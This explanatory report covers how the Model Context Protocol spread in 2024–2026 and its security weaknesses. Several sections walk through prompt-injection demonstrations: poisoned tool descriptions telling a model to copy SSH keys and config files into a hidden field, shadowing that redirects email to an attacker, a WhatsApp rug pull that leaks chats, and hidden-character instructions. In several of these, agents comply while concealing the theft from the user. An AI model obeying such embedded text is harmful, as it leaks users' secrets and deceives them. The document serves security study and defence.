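# Adoption and security of the Model Context Protocol in 2025

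## What the protocol does and what "outpaced" would mean

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data, such as a company's files, a calendar or a code repository. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it on 25 November 2024, and within about a year the other main AI companies supported it too. Over the same months, security researchers published many ways to abuse it. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency wrote in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guidance document for organisations that use the protocol, that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model".

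That sentence could mean several things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the protocol works.

### The integration problem

A language model on its own only produces text. Before an assistant can read a file or look up an order, somebody has to write code that connects the application using the model to the file system or the order database. Anthropic complained in its launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, that every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

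David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer, ran into a small version of this problem in mid-2024, when he kept copying text between Claude Desktop and his code editor. He took the idea of a protocol to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and they built it together. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), they called the difficulty an "M times N problem". They based their solution on the Language Server Protocol, which means code editor makers don't have to write separate support for each programming language.

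The arithmetic is simple. If N applications each need to reach M services, developers may have to write up to N × M separate links. With 10 applications and 50 services that makes 500. Under a shared standard each application implements its side once and each service gets one server, so the total falls to about N + M, or 60. An eleventh application would cost another 50 links in the old arrangement and a single implementation in the new one. Both totals are idealised: few applications need all fifty services, and several people may write rival servers for the same service. (Soria Parra and Spahr-Summers expected something like 25 for the code-hosting site GitHub alone.)

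The saving also affects security. When each link is custom work, the maker of the application usually writes it, or at least chooses it. An MCP server works with any compatible application, and Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) advertised that anyone can build one. The first design principle in the launch specification of the Model Context Protocol (2024) was that servers "should be extremely easy to build". A server written by a careless or malicious developer can therefore work with as many applications as one written by a good developer.

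### Hosts, clients and servers

The MCP host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop, Cursor or ChatGPT. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to the host through the protocol. The MCP client is the part of the host that connects to a server, and the host runs a separate client for each connection. People sometimes use "client" more loosely to mean the whole application. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the code editor Visual Studio Code is the host, and it opens one client for the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another for a server that reads the user's files.

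A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox, queries a database or deletes a file. Servers can also offer documents and ready-made prompts, but the protocol's creators said in the Latent Space interview that tool calls make up 95% or more of integrations.

A local server runs on the user's own machine. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the host connects to it over the network by HTTP. On launch day, only local servers were available. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) reported in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that the only way to try the protocol was to run servers alongside Claude Desktop, after editing a configuration file by hand.

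### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in San Francisco. The project's documentation works through this case, and the messages go as follows:

1. The client sends the server a request named `tools/list`.
2. The server returns its tools. Each entry has a name (`weather_current`), a description in ordinary English ("Get current weather information for any location worldwide") and a specification of the inputs: here a location, which the tool requires, and optional units.
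3. The host merges the lists from all its connected servers into one and makes that list available to the model.
4. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and writes out a call to it, with San Francisco as the location and imperial units.
5. The host works out which server offers that tool, and the matching client sends the server a `tools/call` request.
6. The server does the work and returns the result as text: 68°F, partly cloudy, light winds from the west.
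7. The host adds this text to the conversation. The model reads it and either answers the user or calls another tool.

A revision of July 2026 changed how connections open, but listing and calling already worked through these two requests in the launch version.

Between steps 4 and 5, the host can choose to stop and ask the user for approval. Under the launch rules of the Model Context Protocol (2024), there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The current rules have the same "should". The maintainers conceded in the November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) that MCP "itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A protocol fixes the format of messages, and a message format cannot make a dialog box appear on a screen, so much of the security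 of any setup depends on the makers of hosts and servers.

The list from step 2 can change later. A server may notify the client that its tools have changed, and the client then typically fetches the new list. According to the NSA, a server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities or new access to data this way without a new request for consent.

### Outside text and the user's permissions

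Outside text reaches the model at two points in this sequence. The first is when it receives the tool descriptions, which the server's developer writes. The model can read these before it calls any tool, including the descriptions of tools it never uses. The second is when it receives a tool's results, which may contain text from people unconnected to the server, such as the sender of an email that a mail tool fetched or someone who posted on a web page that a browsing tool opened. Because an honest server can deliver hostile text this way, careful vetting of servers protects against bad descriptions but does little about bad results.

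Either route allows prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. Injection through a tool's description or other metadata is called tool poisoning. Soria Parra explained in another podcast interview, Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), that models are vulnerable because they receive everything as one long run of text, with nothing to separate trustworthy sources from the rest. He added that MCP amplifies the problem because it connects applications to more outside sources.

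The launch rules required servers to sanitise what their tools returned and said clients should validate results before passing them to the model. Developers are used to doing this against ordinary software attacks, for example by stripping program code out of a field that should hold a name. A plain-English request for a copy of a file is much harder to filter, because it looks like any other sentence in an email.

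Injection matters more when a model can call tools, because a tool call acts with somebody's permissions, and normally not the attacker's. The security researcher Nicolás Padilla (2026) writes in *Exposed by Design* that local servers run under the user's identity and inherit access to the user's files. The maintainers state in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* that a malicious local server can execute any code simply because the user has run it, and that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox", meaning that it does not confine the program.

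A remote server typically acts with whatever account access the user has granted it. The NSA gives the example of the GitHub server, which may receive permission to read and write in all of a user's repositories, public and private. Other remote servers require no credentials, so anyone who finds the address of one can use its tools with whatever access the operator has given the server.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone has tricked it into using its own permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. The name dates to 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a compiler on a commercial timesharing system that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the file that held the system's billing records. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote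 the records. An assistant makes the same mistake when it reads a stranger's email and then uses its owner's access to fetch private documents for the stranger.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* applies the term to a narrower case involving OAuth, the common web standard that lets a user grant an application limited access through tokens instead of a password. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under a single identity. When a user approves that identity, the browser stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service detects the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the user's account.

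Padilla notes that researchers had already documented prompt injection and confused-deputy attacks in AI agents that used tools before there was a common protocol for them. MCP added new channels for such attacks, including tool lists, and made it easy to combine tools in risky ways. The maintainers argued on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that the risk belongs to the session rather than to any single server, because users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone but becomes dangerous when the same session also takes in text from strangers and can send data out.

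### Three senses of "outpaced"

Some of the points the NSA lists to support its sentence concern the protocol's design, which leaves access control, approvals and logging largely to whoever builds the software. Under the heading of real-world security issues, the NSA also includes an attack on WhatsApp messages that researchers staged themselves, which proves that the method works but not that anyone lost data. The NSA's sentence therefore combines at least three claims, about order, coverage and harm, and any one of them could be true while another is false.

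The claim about order is that people used the protocol widely before basic safeguards existed. Testing it requires knowing when companies and developers adopted MCP and when each safeguard appeared, first in the specification and then in products that people could install. Deciding which safeguards count as basic is harder. Authorization rules, for instance, arrived in a revision of 26 March 2025, four months after launch. Soria Parra defends this delay in the Stack Overflow interview, saying that authorization mattered little while all servers were local, since a program on the user's own computer has full access anyway. This is a good defence for authorization, but it doesn't address malicious local servers, where full access is what the attacker wants.

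By the time Latent Space published its interview with MCP's two creators in April 2025, OpenAI and Google had announced support for the protocol. In the interview, which took place while the authorization rules were still a draft, the creators said they had no finished solution for how users could tell safe servers from unsafe ones. They also said they were adding features slowly because a mistake in a protocol is very hard to undo without breaking software that already depends on it. So some of the delay was deliberate, though users were no less exposed in the meantime.

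A deeper objection to the claim that adoption came before security is that some of these dangers had no reliable fix to wait for. Soria Parra attributes a good part of MCP's security trouble to language models themselves, and compares malicious local servers to malicious packages in npm, the public library of JavaScript code, which developers also download and run on trust. If no reliable defence against prompt injection existed, then adoption outpaced security for every assistant that reads outside text and can act on it. MCP's own contribution would be how many people and accounts it exposed, and how quickly. The objection is strong for prompt injection but much weaker for missing logins and excessive permissions, which the software industry has known how to fix for decades.

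Coverage is measured by the share of servers and clients that lacked a given safeguard at a given time. Scans of source code, public registries and live servers provide the most direct evidence. In July 2026, for example, Padilla tested 414 servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% of them, about 380, had no OAuth login. The sample leaves out local servers and those on private company networks. It may also lean toward open servers, because an outsider without credentials can hardly test tools that sit behind a login. Some servers, such as one that provides weather forecasts, may not need a login.

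Scans of servers also reveal almost nothing about the hosts that connect to them. Researchers have to test each host application to learn whether it asks for approval, shows users the full tool description or warns them when the description changes. Experiments that feed poisoned descriptions to models also provide evidence about the host side, since a model that refuses to follow them is a safeguard, though an unreliable one. Even complete counts for both servers and hosts would miss the combinations that worry the protocol's maintainers, in which each server passes inspection but the session as a whole is unsafe.

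The claim about harm is the most serious of the three and the hardest to establish. It requires evidence that real users lost data, money or control of a machine, and a reason to think the missing safeguard would have prevented the loss. Demonstrations and entries in public catalogues of software flaws are weaker evidence. They show that an attack was possible, sometimes that it was easy, and occasionally how many people had installed the vulnerable program. Attack success rates from a laboratory are weaker still, because they depend on which attacks the researchers chose and don't measure how often anyone tries those attacks on real users.

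Incident reports, by contrast, probably miss cases. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record very little, so a victim may have no way of knowing that an assistant sent a file to the wrong place. A short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that little harm occurred, but it isn't evidence of hidden harm either. Even when an incident is known, MCP may not have caused it. For example, a thief who published a malicious MCP server could have published some other malicious package instead.

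## How fast the protocol spread, and what the counts measure

The main AI companies announced when they adopted MCP, but the number of people who used it is much harder to establish. The popular numbers are counts of software downloads and directory listings, and neither is a good measure of how many users an attacker could reach.

### From launch to a shared foundation

Anthropic launched the protocol on 25 November 2024 with support in Claude Desktop and software development kits (SDKs), which are code libraries that handle the protocol's messages. It also published servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, the Postgres database and a few other systems. The payments company Block and the software company Apollo had already built MCP into their systems, and four makers of programming tools (Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph) were still adding it to theirs. Two popular code editors, Cursor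 and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, later became hosts. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an online guide with a monthly adoption tracker, dates built-in support in Visual Studio Code to May 2025.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, adopted the protocol on 26 March 2025. Willison (2025) reproduced the post OpenAI's developer account made that day, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) confirms that chief executive Sam Altman announced it the same day. At first the support covered only the Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers building their own agents. OpenAI promised support in the ChatGPT desktop app in the following months, so timelines that date it to March 2025 are too early. Google followed on 9 April, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, confirmed that the Gemini models would support MCP.

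Microsoft both adopted the protocol and helped build it. Den Delimarsky, a Microsoft engineer, worked on the OAuth login for remote servers. Until then, most servers had run locally, which limited their use in large companies, according to GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*. Microsoft's Asha Sharma reported in Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) that Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, had gone from a small set of tools to thousands by the protocol's first anniversary.

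In September 2025, OpenAI added a "developer mode" to ChatGPT that let the assistant use any tool on an MCP server, including tools that change data. VentureBeat reported that it was open to subscribers on the $20 and $200 monthly plans, so people outside software companies could turn it on too. OpenAI called the mode "powerful but dangerous" and told users to watch for prompt injection, model mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information.

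OpenAI's current documentation for the feature, *ChatGPT Developer mode*, still includes the same warning. By default, ChatGPT now asks users to confirm any action that writes data, and it assumes a tool can write data unless the server labels it read-only. The server's developer supplies that label, so the check is better at catching an honest developer's mistakes than at stopping a dishonest developer. Users can also tell ChatGPT to remember an approval for the rest of a conversation. OpenAI clearly knew about the main risks when it extended the protocol to paying consumers, and it left them to judge much of that risk themselves.

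The maintainers opened a preview of an official registry, a public list where users and programs can find servers, on 8 September 2025. They had first shared the idea in March, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog. For more than nine months after the protocol's launch, anyone looking for a server had to rely on unofficial directories, which already listed thousands.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after Linux and other open-source software. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the new foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. The same maintainers kept control of the protocol's technical direction, so the transfer affected ownership more than daily work.

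### Why adoption was cheap

AI companies had tried to connect their models to outside tools before MCP. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer on MCP's steering committee, recalled in GitHub's account that each platform had built its own plugin system and extensions, which "just didn't get much traction". MCP was open source from the start, so a rival could support it without buying a licence from Anthropic or sending traffic through its servers.

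The SDKs removed most of the remaining work. A developer could write an ordinary function, such as one that searches a customer database, and let the SDK handle the protocol's message formats. Developers could also copy from the working servers that Anthropic published at launch.

Language models could also write much of a server's code. Anthropic advertised at launch that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "adept at quickly building MCP server implementations", and many developers soon used models this way. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) looked for traces of AI help in the first month of each public server's code history, such as code changes that credited an AI tool as co-author and configuration files for AI coding tools. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The method misses AI help that left no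 trace and doesn't distinguish servers written entirely by a model from those where a model fixed a few lines. However, changes in labelling alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

Cheap servers made the protocol useful quickly. They also made it cheap to publish a server that nobody had reviewed and nobody would maintain.

### The 97 million figure

The most widely repeated measure of MCP's success is 97 million SDK downloads a month. The maintainers claimed over 97 million monthly downloads and 10,000 active servers on the Model Context Protocol blog on 9 December 2025, when they announced the protocol's move to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, published the same day, specified that the downloads were of the Python and TypeScript SDKs. No earlier statement of the figure has turned up.

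Several accounts from 2026 present the 97 million figure as new. AlgeriaTech's *From Experimental Spec to Infrastructure Layer*, for example, reports that MCP crossed 97 million on 25 March 2026. The same mistake even appears in *MCP is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from the vice-president of developer experience at the foundation that now owns the protocol. The slides give 68 million for November 2025 and 97 million for March 2026.

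The later date can't be right. *The Complete Guide* takes its monthly counts of the TypeScript SDK directly from npm's own records:

| Month | Downloads of the TypeScript SDK from npm |
|---|---|
| November 2024 (launch on the 25th) | 13,822 |
| December 2024 | 102,851 |
| April 2025 | 4.2 million |
| May 2025 | 20.9 million |
| October 2025 | 33.8 million |
| November 2025 | 35.0 million |
| December 2025 | 38.5 million |
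| February 2026 | 71.7 million |
| March 2026 | 141.9 million |
| October 2026 | 295.6 million |

The TypeScript SDK alone had far more than 97 million downloads in March 2026, so the December 2025 date fits better. TypeScript downloads were about 35 million in November 2025, so the Python SDK would have needed about 62 million to bring the total to 97 million. That is plausible, but the guide has no Python counts from that period to confirm it.

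The slides also claim that downloads grew 970-fold between launch and March 2026, which implies a starting figure of 100,000 in November 2024. *The Complete Guide* used to give the same starting figure, but its latest edition drops the figure because it was an untraceable third-party estimate of server downloads rather than SDK downloads.

In an April 2026 speech summarised in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026), Soria Parra put downloads at more than 110 million a month. He was probably using an old figure, because npm downloads of the TypeScript SDK alone were already at 140 million. On 28 July, the maintainers reported "close to half-a-billion downloads a month" across four SDKs on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave a lower figure of 400 million, four times the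 level at the start of the year. By mid-November 2026, *The Complete Guide* counted about 656 million downloads in 30 days for the Python and TypeScript SDKs together.

### Why downloads are not users

A download is one request for a copy of a library, and most requests are probably automated. Software teams commonly test each change to their code on a new virtual computer, which has to download every library again. If one developer's project runs its tests 20 times a day without saving copies, it adds about 600 downloads a month.

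Some other software also installs the MCP library, including OpenAI's agent toolkit and LangChain, a popular framework for building AI applications. A developer who installs either one adds to MCP's total without necessarily connecting to any server.

People joining and leaving don't easily explain the monthly changes in downloads. TypeScript downloads rose fivefold between April and May 2025 and doubled between February and March 2026, then stayed flat in April. Python downloads fell from 330 million in August 2026 to 230 million in September, while the number of new servers in the official registry nearly doubled. It's unlikely that almost a third of Python users gave up on MCP in one month and that many came back in October. It seems more likely that a few large automated systems changed how they store or fetch their libraries, although nobody has published an explanation.

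The servers themselves have far fewer downloads. Stein found about 14 million in February 2026, when npm recorded 71.7 million downloads of the TypeScript SDK. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, so the true number is higher. But the gap suggests that much of the SDK total comes from sources other than people installing public servers, such as automated tests, bundled copies and private projects.

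SDK downloads can also undercount use. One company may download the library once, build a remote server with it and serve a million people. Some developers write their own code for the protocol instead of using an official SDK. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that 18.9% of 1,723 host applications on GitHub were built this way. The downloads are reasonable evidence that developers' activity grew enormously during 2025, but the number of users can't be calculated from them.

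There is little direct evidence about users. In the anniversary post of November 2025, the maintainer Tadas Antanavicius referred to "millions of MCP end-users" without giving a source. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that millions of people used the servers in Claude's directory every day. The directory had grown from just over 75 connectors in December 2025 to more than 950, so the 2026 figure is weak evidence of how many people used them in 2025.

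### Listed servers and working servers

The official registry held "close to two thousand entries" on 25 November 2025. Two weeks later, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers. Both counts can be true because listing a server in the registry is optional, and many developers had not listed theirs. But neither Anthropic nor the maintainers defined "active", so nobody can repeat Anthropic's count.

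The registry's own total can overstate the number of servers, because its software returns one entry for each version of a server. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports 257,748 entries for 64,935 different servers on 15 November 2026. The anniversary figure was also given in "entries", so it may count some servers more than once.

Unofficial directories listed far more servers than the registry in 2025, but a large share of their entries were unusable. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected the contents of several directories and checked whether each project was real and usable. MCP.so listed 16,646 servers, of which 7,223 passed, and MCP Market listed 14,280, of which 3,765 passed. The directories also overlapped heavily. Four of them add up to about 39,000 servers, but the whole study found only 17,630 projects. Just under half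 of these (8,656) were valid, and the rest were abandoned, empty placeholders or otherwise unusable.

Stein also filtered a different collection, drawn mainly from GitHub and the Smithery registry, from 73,338 possible servers down to 19,388. Some of the rejects were duplicates, documentation or unrelated code. Others may have been working servers that failed one of Stein's tests, such as having at least one star (a GitHub user's bookmark) or a clear description of their tools. The discarded three-quarters are therefore a poor estimate of how many servers were dead, but they show how far a raw search result can exceed a checked list.

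Totals have since grown well beyond this. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gathered 124,267 projects from 17 directories, after removing duplicates and projects without code. Requiring code is a stricter test than counting listings, but it doesn't show whether anyone runs the projects.

Most public servers probably have hardly any users. For *Building MCP servers in the real world*, Orosz and Nilsson (2025) interviewed Jeremiah Lowin, who created FastMCP, the leading Python framework for building servers. He estimated that perhaps 10 public servers were heavily used and that the rest were a "massive long tail" with close to zero users, many of them built for personal use. This is one person's impression, but Lowin is well placed to judge, and low use is unsurprising when people can have a model write a server for a weekend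 project.

Lowin also disputed the popular joke that MCP had more builders than users. He argued that the users were mostly inside companies, where employees connected assistants to company databases through servers that never appeared in a public directory. Soria Parra made the same point in his April 2026 speech. At the same event, Uber engineers said their company had more than 60,000 agent runs a week and an internal registry of MCP servers.

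So a directory can list many servers that nobody uses and still miss most of the servers that people depend on. This matters for security scans that sample public listings and weight each server equally, because a flaw in one of Lowin's 10 popular servers could affect more people than the same flaw in thousands of abandoned ones. Scans of public code will also usually miss companies' private servers.

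### From reading to acting

The kind of tool people connect also affects how much an attack can achieve. Stein had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort 177,436 tools from public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 by what they do. "Perception" tools read data, "reasoning" tools analyse it, and "action" tools change something outside the assistant, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Fourteen experts labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model about 81% of the time.

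Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let a model operate a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose even more, from 21% to 71%, so hobby projects can't account for the trend. The number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

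Stein estimated use from download records, which show only that somebody installed a server, by assuming that each installation meant one use of every tool on it. A browser server with separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling would therefore count as three uses of action tools, even if the model only read pages. Part of the rise may therefore reflect the popularity of servers with many action tools. The 27% also dates from the protocol's first days, when there were very few downloads to measure. The sample leans heavily towards programmers, with software development and other IT tools making up 90% of server downloads.

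The direction of the change is more certain than its size, and it is bad for security. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to encounter hostile instructions when it can visit the open web, and that it can carry them out only with tools that take actions. A browser tool lets an agent both visit the open web and act.

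## Demonstrations of poisoned tool descriptions

On 1 April 2025, six days after OpenAI announced its support for MCP, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, a blog post that showed how to steal a user's login keys with a tool that adds two numbers. They named the method "tool poisoning". Invariant Labs sold security software for AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the risk, but the post included the full text of the attacks, which let other researchers repeat them.

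### The addition tool

The first tool's code was harmless and simply returned the sum of two numbers. The tool also took a text input called "sidenote", and the tool's description included a long passage addressed to the model. In that passage, the researchers instructed the model to copy two files from the user's computer into the sidenote, and claimed that the tool would fail otherwise. One was Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often contains the credentials for a user's other servers. The other was an SSH private key, which people use instead of a password to log in to remote computers. The researchers also told the model to discuss the mathematics of addition without mentioning the files, so as not to upset the user.

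The researchers connected the tool to Cursor and asked for a sum. Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents to the server as part of the call.

Cursor did ask for permission first, but its approval window showed only a short summary with the tool's name, and even the expanded view left out the full input, including the key. A user could therefore approve what looked like an addition without seeing what else was in the call.

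In a Hacker News discussion titled *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, one developer objected that a server on the user's own machine doesn't need to trick a model into reading the keys, because it can read them itself. This is true of an ordinary local server. Other commenters replied that a remote server has no access to the user's files, but the user's agent does. The same is true of a sandboxed local server. Even without a sandbox, poisoning helps an attacker hide. Someone who searches the program for code that opens files will find none, because the harmful part is a few English sentences where programmers expect documentation.

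### Redirected email

For the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with another fake addition tool. This time the fake tool's description was about the email tool. It included a false claim that all mail had to go to a certain address (the attacker's) to avoid a technical problem, with the real recipient's name in the body of the message. The researchers again told the model not to bother the user with this detail.

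When the user asked Cursor to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker without ever calling the addition tool. This is shadowing, in which a description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tool. Shadowing works because the host gives the model the descriptions from every connected server together.

Approval failed for a different reason here. The user had to approve a call to the email tool, which they had just asked for and which came from a server they trusted. The wrong address appeared only in the details of the call. A careful user could have caught the attack by reading the address, but nothing in the approval window showed that the malicious server was involved.

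### Changing the text after approval

The same post described a third danger, the rug pull, in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs compared this to a known problem with public software libraries, where an attacker can upload a useful package and add harmful code later. Neither experiment used a rug pull. Beurer-Kellner pointed out in the Hacker News discussion that a server can also change its tools for one particular user. A researcher who inspects a remote server may therefore see a clean description while the victim's model gets a poisoned one.

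On 7 April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated a rug pull in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*. The researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own that offered a "fact of the day". The malicious server's description was a single harmless sentence the first time it ran, but the second time the server supplied a new description full of instructions about WhatsApp.

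According to the new text, every WhatsApp message had to go to a "proxy" number, which belonged to the attacker. Each message also had to include the user's recent chats, supposedly to prove the user's identity. The next time the user asked Cursor to send a message, the agent sent the chats to the attacker through WhatsApp. It never called the fact-of-the-day tool, and no stolen data passed through the malicious server, so sandboxing that server would not have prevented the theft.

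Invariant Labs reported that the attack could take a user's entire chat history "when in context". The instructions told the model to copy the result of an earlier request for the list of chats, so if the agent hadn't fetched any chats, it had nothing to copy.

The user still had to approve the message, and this time the window did contain the stolen text. But the researchers had put a long run of spaces after the word "Hi", which pushed the rest of the message off the right-hand side, and Cursor hid the scroll bar. The recipient appeared only as a phone number, which most people wouldn't recognise even if it belonged to a friend. The earlier approval, given when installing the malicious server, didn't protect the user either, because the server had since replaced the description they approved.

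The three terms overlap because poisoning concerns where the harmful text is, a rug pull concerns when it arrives, and shadowing concerns whose tool does the damage. The first addition tool involved only poisoning, because the text was harmful from the start and the model called the tool that contained it. The email attack also used shadowing, and the WhatsApp attack used both shadowing and a rug pull. Showing users the full input would have exposed the first attack. A warning about changed descriptions would not have, since the description never changed, but it would have been a good defence against the WhatsApp attack.

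A warning that a tool's description has changed wouldn't stop every rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes rug pulls in which the server's code changes but the description stays the same. For example, an email tool could start sending a copy of every message to its developer under the same description. *MCP-38* reports that, as of March 2026, MCP clients still didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed.

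### Before any tool is called

In *Jumping the line* (2025), posted on 21 April, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a malicious tool description can influence the model as soon as the host connects to the server, before the user or the model has chosen any tool. The firm called this "line jumping".

Its example was a tool that supposedly described the user's computer. The tool's description contained a false claim that the computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was actually a command that let every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. The researchers found that the applications they tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they used other tools.

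A poisoned description can influence the model before any tool is called, but in this example the damage still requires the model to run a command through another tool, and the host may ask the user first. Trail of Bits argued that asking for approval wouldn't help much. Several coding applications let users turn off approval for commands, and people often ask an assistant for help with things they don't know well. Someone who needs help with Linux commands is unlikely to notice a strange beginning to one of them.

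Some harms don't need a tool call. Trail of Bits suggested that a tool description could make a model write code with subtle security holes or leave certain warnings out of its summaries. Its post didn't demonstrate either attack. If these attacks work, asking the user to approve tool calls offers no protection, because the harm is in the model's answer.

Two days later, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) demonstrated a less conspicuous theft. The malicious tool posed as a spellchecker that also handled legal compliance. Its description told the model to do nothing unusual until the words "thank you" appeared in the conversation, and then to send the tool everything written so far. An attacker could choose a more selective trigger, such as a number in the format of a bank account. This is ordinary poisoning rather than shadowing, because the model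 calls the malicious tool. The delay makes the attack harder to catch, because a user who tries the tool once or twice may see nothing wrong.

### Could users have caught it?

Several of these attacks depended on interfaces that showed users too little of the tool descriptions. Invariant Labs recommended that hosts display the full descriptions and mark which parts the model can see.

Displaying tool descriptions may not reveal the instructions hidden in them. In *MCP*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a description can contain characters that Claude can read but that are invisible on screen. He hid an instruction this way in a tool that prints a message of the day. He saw nothing odd when he inspected the description in Claude Desktop, but Claude followed the instruction and called a different tool first. Rehberger had told Anthropic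 more than 14 months earlier that Claude follows such text, and the company hadn't considered it a security vulnerability. He credited Claude Desktop with asking permission before each MCP tool call, which makes large-scale attacks much harder.

People also choose badly when they have the information. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) asked 20 participants to pick servers from a simulated platform, and 15 chose at least one malicious server. After participants were told that some servers were malicious, one found all four and eight found none. Only one participant correctly explained how the rug pull worked. The sample was small, and people may be more careful with their own computers than in an exercise. But the participants who failed after the warning had more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary user has.

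The model itself might refuse to follow a poisoned description. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports a November 2025 test of a close copy of the first addition tool on seven applications. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue refused to read the files. The attack partly succeeded in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Langflow, and fully succeeded in Cursor, more than seven months after the original disclosure.

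It's hard to say how much of this was due to Cursor itself. The three applications that refused were running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Huang and colleagues attribute the refusals to the model. They ran Cursor on its default setting, which uses several models, so a weaker model may explain some of the difference. But Claude Code was also running Sonnet 4.5 and did worse than Claude Desktop, so the model can't be the whole explanation unless the results vary from run to run. The researchers give only one verdict for each application and attack, so that variation can't be ruled out.

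They also found that five of the seven applications accepted new tool descriptions without any check for malicious content, and the other two checked only partially. Most of the protection in late 2025 therefore came from the model's training. A user who switches to another model in the same application may lose that protection without knowing.

### Does the weakness belong to MCP?

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argued in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (9 April 2025) that the danger arises whenever a language model has tools and also reads text that an attacker could have written, whether or not it uses the protocol. He pointed out that the WhatsApp server might be vulnerable even without a malicious server beside it, because a stranger could send the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions for the model.

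Invariant Labs added this experiment to its WhatsApp post on the same day. The attacker needed only the user's phone number. When Cursor fetched the list of chats, it also fetched the attacker's message, and the agent followed the instructions in it and leaked the user's contacts.

This version took more work because the researchers' original instructions failed, and they had to disguise the new ones as the end of one message record and the start of something else. They suspected that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, possibly because developers train them to. If so, attackers have good reason to put their instructions in descriptions, but an experiment with one application isn't enough to confirm this.

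Poisoned descriptions are also older than MCP. In 2023, ChatGPT had plugins, which outside developers described to the model in plain English. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) reports that the description of one plugin, AMZPRO, which helped people write product listings for Amazon, included an instruction to always answer in English. With AMZPRO enabled, ChatGPT replied in English to a request written in Urdu, even though it never used the plugin. Trail of Bits named the same effect "line jumping" almost two years later.

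In another case from the study, the travel firm Expedia had written in its plugin's description that ChatGPT should always use Expedia for any travel question. The researchers installed it alongside plugins from two competitors, and ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. Nobody lost any data, but unlike the demonstrations of 2025, this case involved a real product that users could install. The researchers also warned that a developer could change a plugin's description after OpenAI had accepted it, which is effectively a rug pull. OpenAI told them that the issues posed no security risk to its platform.

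Willison was right that the mechanism doesn't depend on MCP. Rehberger's post supports this with a demonstration in which a tool description controlled ChatGPT's answer through AI Actions, the system that replaced plugins.

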